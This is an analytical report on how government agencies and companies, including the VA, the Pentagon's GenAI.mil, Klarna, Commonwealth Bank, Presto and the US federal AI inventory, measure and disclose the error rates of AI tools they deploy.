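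The VA health service shares its reporting system with the military's Defense Health Agency. The system receives about 180,000 reports a year, and inspectors who searched it for any mention of AI found none.

This could happen even if AI was causing harm. In an invented example, a clinician asks a chat tool to summarise a long chart, and the summary omits a penicillin allergy. A month later another doctor relies on the summary and prescribes penicillin, and the patient has a reaction. A nurse reports the reaction, and the safety manager correctly files it as a medication error. But the form has no AI category to prompt anyone to ask about the summary, and the record doesn't show that AI wrote it. An investigator might reasonably conclude that the first clinician forgot the allergy.

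If 100 such events happened in a year, they would make up one in 1,800 reports and would probably be scattered across several categories. The failed search is therefore very weak evidence that the tools are safe.

The department needs both an AI category and a label on AI-written text. People can use the category to report AI's role when they suspect it, and the label lets an investigator discover that role later, even if nobody suspected it at the time. Labels would also let the department count the records written with AI. Without that count, a rise from 50 reports to 100 could mean that the tools had got worse, that twice as many clinicians were using them, or that staff had become better at reporting.

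Even then, to estimate an error rate, reviewers would have to compare a random sample of AI-written notes with the information the clinician supplied. The Inspector General cites error rates from a study by Elham Asgari and colleagues, but they tested different prompts on different records, so their results don't establish the department's error rate.

The department would have time to do this if its estimate of time saved is right. One thousandth of the saving would be 200 to 300 hours a week, enough to check 800 to 1,200 notes at 15 minutes each. The inspectors did similar checks in their own work. They used Copilot Chat, with prompts that had already been evaluated, to review interview transcripts and other evidence, and then checked the output against the sources.

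The department accepted two of the VA Office of Inspector General's three recommendations in full and the other in principle. It aims to finish the work by April 2027, 15 months after the first warning. The National Center for Patient Safety now has a seat on a committee that assesses AI. The center also plans to add an AI category to the reporting system and train staff to use it. It asked the Defense Health Agency for such a category in 2025 but did not get a decision.

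These are useful changes, but the response includes only a promise of unspecified "transparency mechanisms" and no clear commitment to label AI-written text. Without labels, staff would often have to guess whether AI was used. The patient-safety centre's AI lead told inspectors that this was "very tricky" and that "We don't have the best answer yet."

### GenAI.mil at the Pentagon

The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, launched GenAI.mil on 9 December 2025 to give its roughly 3 million military personnel, civilian employees and contractors access to commercial AI models. The launch announcement from the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025), named Google's Gemini as the first of several models. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told everyone to start using the platform immediately.

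DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here* cites sources who said formal training and comprehensive guides were not ready. An infantry corporal was pleased that operating procedures he had drafted with AI covered points he hadn't thought of, but he warned that people had to check the output. A reservist got acceptable 60-day training plans that lacked the proper military terms. A defence official complained that the platform used stored web pages by default, which the official called "catastrophic for accuracy", and said most users would not know how to turn this off. The official offered no measurements, but the claim would be easy to test by asking the same questions with the setting on and off.

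In February, the Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* cited the platform's "proven reliability, evidenced by its 100% uptime since launch". Uptime is the share of time a service is available, and it doesn't measure whether a chatbot's answers are correct.

The department's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, told Congress in May that staff were using GenAI.mil's agents to search federal law and get real-time guidance on the law of armed conflict. Stanley (2026) wrote in *Written Statement for the Record* that the agents were "replacing static manuals" with "dynamic, responsible tools". Somebody approves a manual's text before publication, and everyone who opens the same edition reads the same rule, whereas an AI system may give two people different answers to the same question without anyone having approved either. A mistake about the law of armed conflict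 could be far more serious than one in a job description. The testimony includes counts of users, agents and trained staff, but no accuracy figure.

In June the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said of the danger of hallucinations that there was "risk in everything" and that the department had guardrails. DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026) reports that he compared the rules for AI with those for a web browser. The VA's leaders made much the same comparison. Its weakness in both cases is that rules on what people may type into a tool don't help them judge whether its answer is right.

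As an example of time saved, Michael cited a report to Congress that would take staff 200 hours without AI and five with it. Staff presumably spend much of the 200 hours reading the source papers. If they no longer read them, they will find it harder to notice errors in a report that goes to readers outside the department. Whether five hours is enough depends on how many errors remain in the finished report, which Michael did not mention.

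### Who counts as a user

User figures are much more plentiful, but they are inconsistent. On 22 September, James Mazol, a senior research official, said that 1.7 million people had used the platform, about half a million of them "power users" (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). Two days later, Graham reported more than 2 million users in a single week (2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

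Earlier counts came from a Pentagon official quoted in DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil* and from a CDAO (2026) announcement about moving a policy search tool to the platform.

| Date in 2026 | Number | Who it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 February | 1.1 million | "Unique users" to date | DefenseScoop |
| 14 May | Over 1.2 million | "Users" | Stanley |
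| 12 June | 1.5 million | People "using AI every day" | DefenseScoop |
| 23 June | Over 1.6 million | People who "have used" GenAI.mil | CDAO |
| 22 September | 1.7 million | People who "have used" GenAI.mil | Harper |
| 22 September | About 500,000 | People who use generative AI "pretty much every day" | Harper |
| 24 September | Over 2 million | Users in one week | Graham |

The number of people who used a platform in one week can't exceed the number who have ever used it. Either Mazol's 1.7 million was out of date, or the 2 million is a count of something else, such as visits or use of other AI tools.

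Michael's claim that 1.5 million people used AI every day also looks wrong. The figure falls between the totals for May and late June, so it was probably a count of everyone who had ever logged in. The number of prompts also seems too low for that many daily users. By 23 June staff had entered "tens of millions" of prompts, according to CDAO. If just the 1.1 million people who had tried the platform by early February had each entered one prompt every working day since then, the total would have passed 100 million.

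The most informative figure is the half million frequent users, though Mazol gave it as a rough estimate. That is about 17% of the 3 million personnel, while 57% have tried the platform at least once. By May the department had trained just over 30,000 people, or about 2.5% of its users at the time. In June Michael said 50,000 had signed up and there was still a waiting list.

### Unmeasured, unpublished or hard to find

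An agency that gives no error rate may never have measured one, may have kept the result private, or may have published it where few people would look. If the agency never measured its errors, it has to start checking samples. Otherwise, it only has to release the results or display them more prominently.

The Department of Veterans Affairs is the clearest case of an agency not measuring its chat tools' errors. Its Inspector General, who could question officials and search internal records, found that the department could not identify which records AI had helped to write.

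The FDA's case is less certain, because officials presumably had some basis for calling the Elsa pilot very successful, and it may have included accuracy tests. The Pentagon could also have internal results. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that it spent months on security testing before adding ChatGPT to GenAI.mil on 31 August. Security testing checks things like whether outsiders can access the data, so a system can pass and still give wrong answers. Outsiders can't assume that nobody has tested accuracy, but they also have no reason to assume that the results were good.

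Published evidence can also be hard to find. The 70% accuracy threshold for Canada's Charlie became public through documents the tax agency gave Parliament. The Inspector General's report mentions the fruitless search of the patient-safety system in one sentence of the body and omits it from the executive summary. An agency could easily fix this by putting error figures next to its figures for users and time saved.

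All three agencies have good reasons to keep some results confidential. The FDA holds companies' trade secrets and unpublished trial data, which could appear in Elsa's answers. Federal law protects veterans' health information. Pentagon staff can enter sensitive unclassified material into GenAI.mil. A list of subjects the system often gets wrong could also help an adversary decide where to plant false information.

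These reasons justify withholding prompts, answers and detailed error breakdowns, but they are much weaker reasons to withhold an overall error rate. If the Pentagon disclosed that 6% of answers about personnel policy were wrong, an adversary would not learn which ones. The Pentagon could publish the rate with the sample size, the date and its definition of a wrong answer. The VA could release yearly counts of AI-related safety reports and AI-written records without identifying any patient.

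The agencies could also avoid most of the confidentiality problem by testing the tools on public or fictional material. The FDA could ask Elsa about published studies and approved drug labels, and the VA could use fictional patients. The policy search tool that moved to GenAI.mil in June covers more than 50,000 defence policy documents. Experts could write several hundred questions about the public ones, mark the tool's answers and publish the score.

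The Pentagon plans to extend its AI models to secret and top secret networks, where public reporting is harder because even the number of users may be sensitive. It could share test results from those networks in confidence with its inspector general and the congressional committees that oversee it.

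## Customer service and ordering systems in firms

Most private companies have no equivalent of an inspector general, who can search a government agency's records and publish the results, so the public learns about their AI systems mainly from what the companies tell customers and investors. The payment company Klarna announced how much work its chat assistant had taken over from people. Commonwealth Bank of Australia did the same for a phone bot, and Presto Automation for a drive-through ordering system. The announcements all left out how often customers got what they needed without a person's help.

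### Klarna's first month

Klarna, a Swedish company, lets shoppers delay or spread out payments, and customers contact it about refunds, disputes and due dates. On 27 February 2024, Klarna (2024) announced first-month results for a chat assistant built on OpenAI's technology. The assistant had held 2.3 million conversations, two thirds of Klarna's customer service chats, which the company equated to the work of 700 full-time agents. Klarna reported that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents, and that they finished in under 2 minutes, down from 11. Repeat enquiries had fallen by 25%. Klarna expected the assistant to improve its profit by $40 million in 2024.

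The announcement doesn't explain where the 700 comes from. At 11 minutes each, 2.3 million conversations would take about 420,000 hours, a month's work for roughly 2,600 people. The 700 could still be right, because chat agents can serve several customers at once and the assistant may have received the quicker enquiries.

If Klarna's chatbot did receive the easier enquiries, comparing its satisfaction score with the human agents' score is misleading. Suppose human agents satisfy 90% of customers with simple questions and 70% of those with hard ones. The company gives the simple questions to a chatbot, which satisfies 75% of the people who ask them. The chatbot now outscores the human agents, who have only hard questions left, even though customers with simple questions are less satisfied than before. Klarna could have avoided this problem by sending a random share of all enquiries to human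 agents and using those enquiries as a comparison group.

The profit figure has a similar weakness. According to the newsletter Fintech Takes, Klarna's customer service and operations costs fell from $287 million in 2022 to $240 million in 2023, before the assistant launched, and then by a smaller amount, to $203 million, in 2024. The assistant may have saved $40 million, but only if whatever cut costs by $47 million in 2023 stopped reducing them further when the assistant launched.

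### "Lower quality" and two new agents

In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost when organising customer service and ended up with "lower quality". Klarna was recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human. *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) describes this as an apparent turnaround after years of boasting about AI.

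Klarna had only two new freelance agents in its pilot, which let people choose their hours and work from anywhere in Sweden. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reports that Siemiatkowski hoped such workers would eventually replace the "few thousand human agents" Klarna was already using through outsourcing companies. March's *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in Customer Service* (2025) reports that a spokesperson said Klarna was "very much still AI-first" and that Siemiatkowski clarified his remarks within two weeks. The plan was therefore mostly to replace one group of human agents with another, which is weak evidence that the assistant had failed.

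In its earnings report for the first quarter of 2025, Klarna claimed "no drop in consumer satisfaction" after the assistant's launch. If Siemiatkowski's remark about quality meant that the assistant made service worse, the satisfaction score did not reflect the decline. He may instead have meant the quality of the human support, which would not contradict Klarna's claim about the assistant.

Outside opinions of the assistant were mixed. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Customer Experience Dive (2025) that customers complained of generic answers and that the assistant could not handle more complicated questions. The technology writer Gergely Orosz tested it in 2024 and found that it recited Klarna's documents and quickly passed him to a person. He called it "underwhelming" but praised it for not making things up. Handing over early is probably safer than guessing,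 but it means that some of the two thirds of chats the assistant took part in may also have needed a human. Klarna's announcement doesn't separate these from the chats the assistant finished alone.

In May 2025 a Klarna spokesperson told Customer Experience Dive that the assistant handled two thirds of enquiries, had improved response times by 82% and had cut repeat issues by 25%. These figures match the first-month results, since going from 11 minutes to 2 is an 82% reduction. Klarna was either still quoting its first month or had seen no change in 15 months.

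Siemiatkowski gave newer figures when Klarna reported its results for the third quarter of 2025, saying that the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million. Customer service and operations cost $50 million that quarter, up from $42 million a year earlier. This increase is consistent with the reported saving, because the number of active customers had grown by 32%, so the cost per customer fell by about 10%.

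The trend has since reversed. Klarna (2026) reported costs of $58 million in the same category for the second quarter of 2026, up 14% from a year earlier. Active customers rose by 8%, so the cost per customer rose by about 5%. The category covers more than customer service, so the assistant may not have caused the increase. The press release on those results has no figures for the assistant.

Leggett had warned that customers who get poor service eventually leave. Klarna (2026) reported 122 million active customers for the third quarter of 2026, 7% more than a year earlier, so they have not left in large numbers. But people choose Klarna for its payment terms and may rarely contact customer service, so this growth is also weak evidence that the answers are good.

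### What repeat enquiries can reveal

Klarna's reported 25% drop in repeat enquiries comes closer to measuring reliability than any of its other figures. A customer whose refund has not arrived will often get in touch again, whatever they said in a satisfaction survey. If customers do this less often, the first answers may have become more accurate.

Klarna did not give a baseline for its 25% drop in repeat enquiries. The drop could be from 20% of enquiries to 15%, which would spare one customer in 20 a second contact, or from 4% to 3%, which would spare one in 100. Klarna also did not define a repeat enquiry, which could mean another contact within a day, a week or a month.

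The period for counting repeat enquiries matters especially when results cover a single month. A customer who used the assistant on the 29th day had hardly any time to return before Klarna counted repeat enquiries. If the company compared these customers with earlier ones who had more time to return, repeat enquiries would seem to fall even if the answers were no better. Giving both groups the same number of days to return would avoid this.

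Some errors never lead to a second enquiry. A customer might give up on a small refund, complain to the shop or ask their bank to reverse the payment. Another might believe a wrong due date and discover the mistake only when a reminder arrives weeks later. But some customers return because they have a new question or want reassurance about a correct answer.

### Contacts closed without a human

Companies also report the share of contacts received by a bot that end without a human stepping in, often called the containment rate. A high rate saves staff time, but some of those contacts may have ended because the customer gave up.

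In this invented example, 1,000 customers contact a company's bot. In the second column, the company has made the option to speak to a person harder to find, so 100 more customers give up.

| | Easy to reach a person | Hard to reach a person |
|---|---|---|
| Passed to a person | 300 | 200 |
| Solved by the bot | 500 | 500 |
| Customer gave up | 120 | 220 |
| Customer left with a wrong answer | 80 | 80 |
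| Share closed without a human | 70% | 80% |
| Customers helped, if people solve 90% of the cases they receive | 770 | 680 |

The containment rate rises by ten percentage points, even though the bot solves the same number of problems as before and the company helps 90 fewer customers. Counting repeat enquiries might not reveal the change, because customers who could not reach a person the first time have less reason to try again.

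The 80 customers who leave with a wrong answer are the hardest to detect, because they think the bot has helped them. This happened to an Air Canada customer when the airline's chatbot invented a refund policy. The conversation would have looked like a success until the customer tried to claim the refund. The airline argued that it was not responsible for the chatbot's statements, but it had to pay.

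A company can separate these groups fairly cheaply by asking a random sample of customers a week later whether their problem was solved. Klarna could also check its records to see whether promised refunds went through. For questions about rules or policies, experts could mark a sample of answers, as the Canadian and British governments did with their public chatbots.

### Commonwealth Bank's 45 jobs

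Commonwealth Bank of Australia (CBA), the country's largest bank, began using an AI voice bot on its customer enquiry line in June 2025. The bot asks callers what they need and directs them to the right specialist, according to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*. It also verifies callers' identities and handles balance checks. MPA's *CBA culls jobs for AI ahead of Productivity Roundtable* reports the claim that the bot had cut calls by 2,000 a week.

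In July the bank told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 45 customer service jobs because of the bot. These were half of a round of 90 cuts, according to the union's *Voice bot to replace CBA jobs*. Staff told the union that the claimed fall in calls was "an outright lie". They said calls were rising and the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. The union accused the bank of refusing to be open about call volumes and took it to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

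In August the bank reversed the cuts and apologised. A spokesperson said that its first assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the 45 roles were not redundant, according to Information Age's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts, admits error*. The statement did not mention call volumes. The Finance Sector Union's *WIN* reports that management admitted it had not properly considered that an increase in calls would continue for several months. The union was a party to the dispute, but the overtime and the reversal are both consistent with its account.

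The bank and its staff could both have been right about the calls. The bot might have handled 2,000 calls a week while demand grew by 5,000, leaving staff with 3,000 more. If each of the bank's 2,400 or so contact centre staff took even 100 calls a week, 2,000 calls would be less than 1% of the total, and an ordinary busy week could hide the difference. The bank could have measured the bot's effect by keeping it off a random share of calls and comparing what proportion of each group reached staff.

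Even if the claim was correct, it does not seem to justify 45 job cuts. For 2,000 calls a week to fill 45 full-time jobs of 38 hours, each call would have to take about 51 minutes. Identity checks and balance enquiries should take far less. At six minutes each, the calls would take about 200 hours, enough work for five or six full-time jobs. The bot might also have shortened the calls that still reached staff, but the bank would have needed to measure that separately.

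None of these figures shows whether the bot sent callers to the right place. A misdirected caller has to explain the problem again, and a caller the bot wrongly fails to identify may be locked out of their account. In July 2026, iTnews' *CBA to take AI orchestration agent beyond its retail bank* reported that the bank planned to extend its use of a similar technology, an AI agent that connects customers to support.

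### The people behind Presto's drive-through

Presto Automation sold Presto Voice, a system that took spoken orders at US drive-through restaurants. It told investors that the system achieved "non-intervention" rates above 95%, and claimed in five filings that Presto Voice eliminated human order taking. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found these claims misleading (*In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc*, 2025). Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings.

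Until September 2022, every Presto Voice unit in commercial use ran on technology owned by another company, Hi Auto, though Presto described it as its own. Presto then began installing a system it had developed itself, which needed a worker to process every order. The software turned the customer's speech into text and displayed it to a worker off-site, often in the Philippines or India, who entered the order. The software then read a confirmation back to the customer.

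Presto's non-intervention rate counted only the times that restaurant staff stepped in. The off-site workers did not count, so an order that a person in Manila typed in from start to finish could still qualify as "non-intervention". The rates for Presto's own technology depend greatly on who counts as a human:

| Measure | Share of orders |
|---|---|
| No restaurant staff involved, as Presto told investors | Over 95% |
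| No restaurant staff involved, average that Presto disclosed in December 2023 | 85% |
| No human involved, advanced version tested from June 2023 | About 30% |
| No human involved, original version at most locations | 0% |

Some executives had noticed the problem, and in January 2023 one complained that Presto was advertising accuracy above 95% to investors without disclosing that "AI is doing NONE of the work". Presto corrected its claims only after learning of the SEC investigation. In August 2023 it was still saying the system took over 95% of orders "without any human intervention", according to Gizmodo's *The Secret Behind AI Drive-Thrus*.

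A human-intervention rate measures how often workers step in, not how often orders are wrong. Restaurant customers may have received the right food because a person entered every order, and one executive wrote in 2022 that accuracy could reach 95% or more with humans involved. But investors were paying for the prospect of replacing those workers, and the intervention rate was the best guide to how close that was. The rate also helps a restaurant judge what would happen if the off-site workers were unavailable.

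The intervention rate needs to be read together with the rate of wrong orders, because Presto could have lowered the first by telling workers to let doubtful orders through, and more customers would have received the wrong meal. McDonald's ended a three-year trial of AI ordering after mistakes that included, in Ivanova's example, a single order of 260 Chicken McNuggets. Without the total number of orders, that example doesn't show how often the system failed.

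In 2021 Presto advertised speech recognition with "over 94% accuracy even in noisy environments", but didn't specify whether this meant words, items or whole orders. If it meant items, and errors were independent, a five-item order would be entirely correct only about 73% of the time.

The SEC ordered Presto not to break the law again but imposed no fine, after considering the company's financial condition and cooperation. Presto had raised about $59 million from investors in the two share offerings the order describes. In December 2024 it sold its assets to a group led by the investment firm Remus Capital, which put in $18 million. *Presto Automation Transitions to Presto Phoenix* (Mira, 2025) reports that the business continues as Presto Phoenix, with the same staff and product.

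### What US law reaches

The SEC used Section 17(a)(2) of the Securities Act against Presto. That section forbids a company to raise money by making false statements or by omitting an important fact that investors need in order not to be misled by what it did say. The SEC has to prove only negligence, not intent to deceive. It found that Presto had no adequate basis for its claims about Hi Auto's system because Presto lacked a detailed understanding of what that system could do.

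In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled a deceptive advertising case against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. Workado had advertised the tool as 98% accurate, but the FTC said independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general-purpose text, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. The settlement requires Workado to have reliable evidence before it makes such accuracy claims.

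In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that pure silence does not violate Rule 10b-5(b), a securities rule that investors often use in fraud cases, even when another regulation requires disclosure. The investors had complained that a company did not warn them about a coming limit on sulphur in ship fuel, which threatened its oil storage business. Under the rule, investors can sue over an omission only if it makes something the company said misleading.

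Under the ruling, the SEC can still enforce disclosure duties, and a separate law lets investors sue if the documents a company files to sell shares omit required facts. But these duties protect investors, and a chatbot's error rate may matter a great deal to a large bank's customers while hardly affecting the bank's share price.

These rules affect what a company will publish about the bot in the invented example, which closed 70% of contacts and solved 50%. The company couldn't truthfully say that the bot solves 70%. It could say that the bot closes 70% without a human, but a regulator could call that a half-truth if readers took "closes" to mean "solves", as investors misunderstood Presto's term. Publishing the 50%, with the sample size and date, would be accurate, but the company would have to pay for the checking and accept the bad publicity. By publishing nothing, it would avoid both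 and face no risk under Rule 10b-5(b).

US law therefore discourages false accuracy claims more than it encourages true ones. It may even lead cautious companies to report figures such as user numbers instead, which are easy to defend but reveal little about errors. This is still better than many companies inventing accuracy rates, because customers are less likely to rely on a bot that nobody has advertised as accurate.

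### Would good companies publish anyway?

In theory, competition could lead companies to publish their error rates without a legal duty to do so. Suppose four companies have error rates of 2%, 4%, 6% and 8%, and customers assume that any company that stays silent is average, at 5%. The two best companies gain by publishing. Customers then assume that the silent ones average 7%, so the company with 6% publishes too. Only the company with 8% stays silent, and customers can infer that its rate is the highest.

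This works only if customers know that the companies have measured their errors, trust the results and care about them when choosing. Shoppers rarely choose a payment service for its chatbot. Restaurants buying an ordering system have more reason to ask about errors, but many business buyers are in a hurry. Ivanova describes an IBM survey of 2,000 chief executives in which 64% said the risk of falling behind made them invest in some technologies before they clearly understood the value.

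As with the Pentagon's chatbots, a company that worries about helping its competitors could publish an overall error rate and keep the details private. Klarna has already disclosed its assistant's workload, speed and savings, which are at least as useful to a competitor. A company has more reason to worry that publishing a 6% error rate will make it look worse than a rival that gets 10% of answers wrong and publishes nothing. The first companies to publish would face this disadvantage, but it would disappear if all of them published.

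Liability is a stronger reason not to publish error rates. A customer who loses money because of a wrong answer could use a published rate to argue that the company knew its bot was unreliable. But keeping the rate secret does not protect the company from liability. Air Canada had to pay for its chatbot's mistake anyway, and in a lawsuit the other side may be able to obtain internal test results. A company that measures its errors can also fix them or warn customers, which should reduce claims.

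Companies are hard to compare without a standard measure because, like the Canadian and British chatbot teams, they may mark different questions by different rules. Makers of automated vehicles, by contrast, have common federal rules on which crashes to report. Even without an industry standard, a company can track its own progress if it states its definition and keeps to it. Presto was able to explain its figures once the regulator was investigating.

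## The US federal inventory of AI uses

US companies can mostly decide whether to disclose the AI systems they use, but most federal agencies have to publish a list every year. The combined inventory for 2025 has 3,611 entries, from transcription software to facial recognition. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that designs the form, asks agencies whether they have tested their riskiest systems but not what the tests found, so agencies don't have to report how often those systems are wrong.

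### Who has to report

In December 2020, President Trump first ordered agencies to publish AI inventories, through Executive Order 13960. Congress wrote the requirement into law two years later, in the Advancing American AI Act. The main current rules are in OMB director Vought's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), memorandum M-25-21, which replaced a Biden-era memorandum in April 2025. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) specified what agencies had to submit by 22 December 2025 and publish by 28 January 2026.

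The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies do not have to file an inventory, so the federal inventory omits the Pentagon's GenAI.mil, which has more than a million users. Other agencies leave out AI in national security systems and most basic and applied research. They must list research that is meant to produce a tool for the agency or that already influences decisions about individuals.

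Agencies can also keep an entry out of the public version on legal grounds, such as the exemptions in freedom of information law, but not to hide inefficiency or avoid embarrassment. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. It reports that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the tax authority, had 126 active AI uses in June 2025, of which 65 were too sensitive to publish or were exempt research.

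Agencies can report 20 common uses of commercial software in bulk, such as drafting documents, summarising long reports and writing code. Unless a use is high-impact, an agency only has to certify that it uses AI for that purpose. A rollout like the UK's Copilot trial could therefore appear as a few lines on a standard list. The Department of Energy's *DOE AI Use Case Inventory* adds estimated licence counts to these lines, which show how widely the department has distributed the tools but don't measure their accuracy.

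### 3,611 uses and two growth rates

Agencies labelled 445 of the 3,611 uses high-impact, and 215 of those belong to the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*. The label applies when an AI system's output is a principal basis for a decision or action that significantly affects rights, safety or access to services. The VA's share is large partly because it runs hospitals. A spokesperson said in Nextgov/FCW's *VA accounts for majority of all agencies’ safety- and rights-impacting AI* (2025) that many of the department's uses in the previous inventory were medical devices cleared by the Food and Drug Administration.

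Some reports say federal AI use grew by about 70% in 2025 and others say 105%. Both figures are calculated correctly, but from different versions of the 2024 inventory. An early version listed 1,757 uses. The final one listed 2,133, according to FedScoop's *The US government’s annual tally of AI uses is on its way*. ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* mixes the two, giving the 2024 total as 2,133 but also saying that the number of uses more than doubled.

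The lower figure is better because it compares two full inventories. Even so, NASA alone accounts for much of the growth. Its listed uses rose from 18 to 425, but a spokesperson said the agency's actual use had not changed much. NASA had started listing research and development projects that it previously left out, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

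| Comparison | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 inventory | 1,757 | 3,611 | 105% |
| Final 2024 inventory | 2,133 | 3,611 | 69% |
| Final 2024 inventory, leaving NASA out of both years | 2,115 | 3,186 | 51% |

Many of the listed systems are not in use. Agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818 of them, about half, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Of the VA's 367 entries, 138 were deployed, 21 were pilots, 136 were still in development or acquisition, and 72 had been retired, MeriTalk reports. Agencies have to list a retired system for one more year, so a tool that an agency abandons because of repeated mistakes still counts toward that year's total.

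The entries also vary widely in size. The IRS lists 13 voice bots and chatbots for taxpayers, which together handled nearly 25 million sessions in the 2025 filing season. At the other extreme, some agencies listed statistical programming languages as separate uses, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026).

A count of uses is therefore an adoption metric, and a rougher one than a count of active users. It can rise because agencies use more AI, because they split one project into several entries, or because they list something they have had for years. OMB's *2025 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* is meant to show how agencies use AI "to improve their services to the public", but its count of 3,611 entries is not evidence that services have improved. Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, gave another adoption figure,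 saying that more than three quarters of the largest agencies had given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees.

### Thirty-two fields and no error rate

OMB's form has 32 fields, though few entries need all of them. The first 23 can apply to any individually reported use:

| Subject | Fields |
|---|---|
| Identity | ID number; name; agency; bureau; contact email |
| Status | Whether to withhold the entry from the public; stage of development; start date; whether the use is high-impact |
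| Purpose | Topic; type of AI; problem to solve; expected benefits; outputs |
| Supplier and code | Vendor or in-house; whether there is custom code; link to any open-source code |
| Security | Whether the system has an authorization to operate, the standard federal security approval |
| Data and privacy | Data used for training or evaluation; link to any public dataset; whether the use involves personal information; link to any privacy assessment; demographic variables in the model |

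Nearly all of these fields describe the system. For safeguards, an agency states whether the system has security approval and links to the privacy assessment if it is public. The expected benefits are a forecast, even for a system that has been running for ten years. In the field closest to reliability, OMB asks what data were used to evaluate the model, but not how the model scored. An agency could truthfully answer that it tested a fraud detector on 10,000 old claims without disclosing how many the detector got wrong.

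The other nine fields apply only to high-impact uses that are fully deployed. The right-hand column of this table lists results that OMB could ask for but does not:

| Field | What the agency reports | A result that could go with it |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment testing | Whether it has tested the system | Error rate and number of cases tested |
| Impact assessment | Whether it has completed one | Performance compared with the old process |
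| Potential impacts | A description, and how it identified them | Number of people actually affected |
| Independent review | Whether a review has taken place | Problems the reviewer found |
| Ongoing monitoring | Whether it has a process | Error rate in live use |
| Operator training | Whether it has set up training | Share of deliberately planted errors that staff catch |
| Fail-safe | Whether the system has one | How often it was needed, and how often it worked |
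| Appeals | Whether people can appeal | Number of appeals and share upheld |
| Feedback | Steps taken to consult users and the public | Number of complaints about wrong outputs |

The description of potential impacts is free text, and the other eight fields record whether a safeguard exists or what steps the agency took. Knowing that a safeguard exists is useful, because someone wrongly refused a benefit is better off with a right of appeal. But if two agencies used AI to help assess claims, and one reversed 2% of appealed decisions while the other reversed 60%, both would report that they have an appeals process and would look equally careful in the inventory.

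According to Air Force Times, some VA health care entries warn that inaccurate outputs could have clinical or operational consequences if staff do not detect and correct them. The warnings do not include how often this happens.

Agencies should already have some of the missing results, because M-25-21 requires more than the inventory discloses. Before deploying a high-impact system, an agency must test it in ways that reflect expected real-world outcomes. If the agency cannot inspect a vendor's model, it can test the model by sending it questions and checking the answers. The agency must also write an impact assessment that compares the system's expected benefit with existing processes. Someone who did not work on the system must review the assessment, and the official who accepts the risk must sign it. After deployment, the agency must keep testing the system and have people review it periodically,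 where feasible.

However, an agency can follow these rules without calculating an error rate, because the memorandum lets it support the expected benefit with "specific metrics or qualitative analysis". Agencies must plan to stop using a high-impact system that is "not performing at an appropriate level", but the memorandum does not define that level. If an agency decided that 80% accuracy was enough, the public could not learn this from its inventory entry.

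### One entry: Mobile Fortify

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), uses an app called Mobile Fortify to identify people in the field. An officer takes a photo, and the app sends it to systems run by another DHS agency, Customs and Border Protection (CBP), for matching. Biometric Update reports that the app can also send fingerprints and photos of documents.

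ICE labelled the app high-impact in the inventory DHS published in January 2026. These are its answers to some of the general fields and all nine safeguard fields, as reproduced by DHS AI Explorer, a website that displays the department's data:

| Field | ICE's answer |
|---|---|
| Authorization to operate | Yes |
| Personal information | Yes |
| Demographic variables | None |
| Training and evaluation data | ICE did not train, test or evaluate the models; see CBP's entry |
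| Pre-deployment testing | In progress |
| Impact assessment | In progress |
| Potential impacts | To be identified during the impact assessment |
| Independent review | In progress |
| Ongoing monitoring | Protocols in development |
| Operator training | Monitoring protocols in development |
| Fail-safe | In progress |
| Appeals | In progress |
| Feedback | In progress |

The entry shows that the app handles personal information, that ICE depends on another agency's models, and that ICE had not finished any of the safeguards. The answer about training seems to be a copy of the one about monitoring, so nobody may have checked the entry closely. FedScoop noted that ICE was already using the app. ICE still had until April to comply with M-25-21, but "pre-deployment" testing fails in its main purpose if it is unfinished after deployment. Lawfare similarly argues that agencies seem to have treated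 testing as a formality to complete alongside deployment.

The entry doesn't show how often the app identifies the wrong person. If officers scanned 100,000 people, the app would misidentify 10 of them at an error rate of one in 10,000 scans, or 1,000 at a rate of one in 100. ICE could give the same answers in both cases. The entry also omits how many people officers have scanned, how often the app misses a true match, and what happens to someone it misidentifies.

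If ICE completed the safeguards, people would be better protected, but the published entry would only change from "in progress" to "yes". Readers would still not know how many mistakes the app had made. In the demographic field, "None" means that the model does not explicitly use characteristics such as race or age as inputs, but its error rate could still differ between groups.

Lawfare describes a different kind of fault in Hurricane Score, an ICE algorithm that estimates how likely someone is to abscond. One of its inputs was how closely ICE was already monitoring the person, so people under closer supervision were more likely to get a high score, which could justify supervising them even more closely. An agency could have a monitoring process, trained staff and an appeals route and still miss this. Comparing people's scores with whether they later absconded would be a more direct check.

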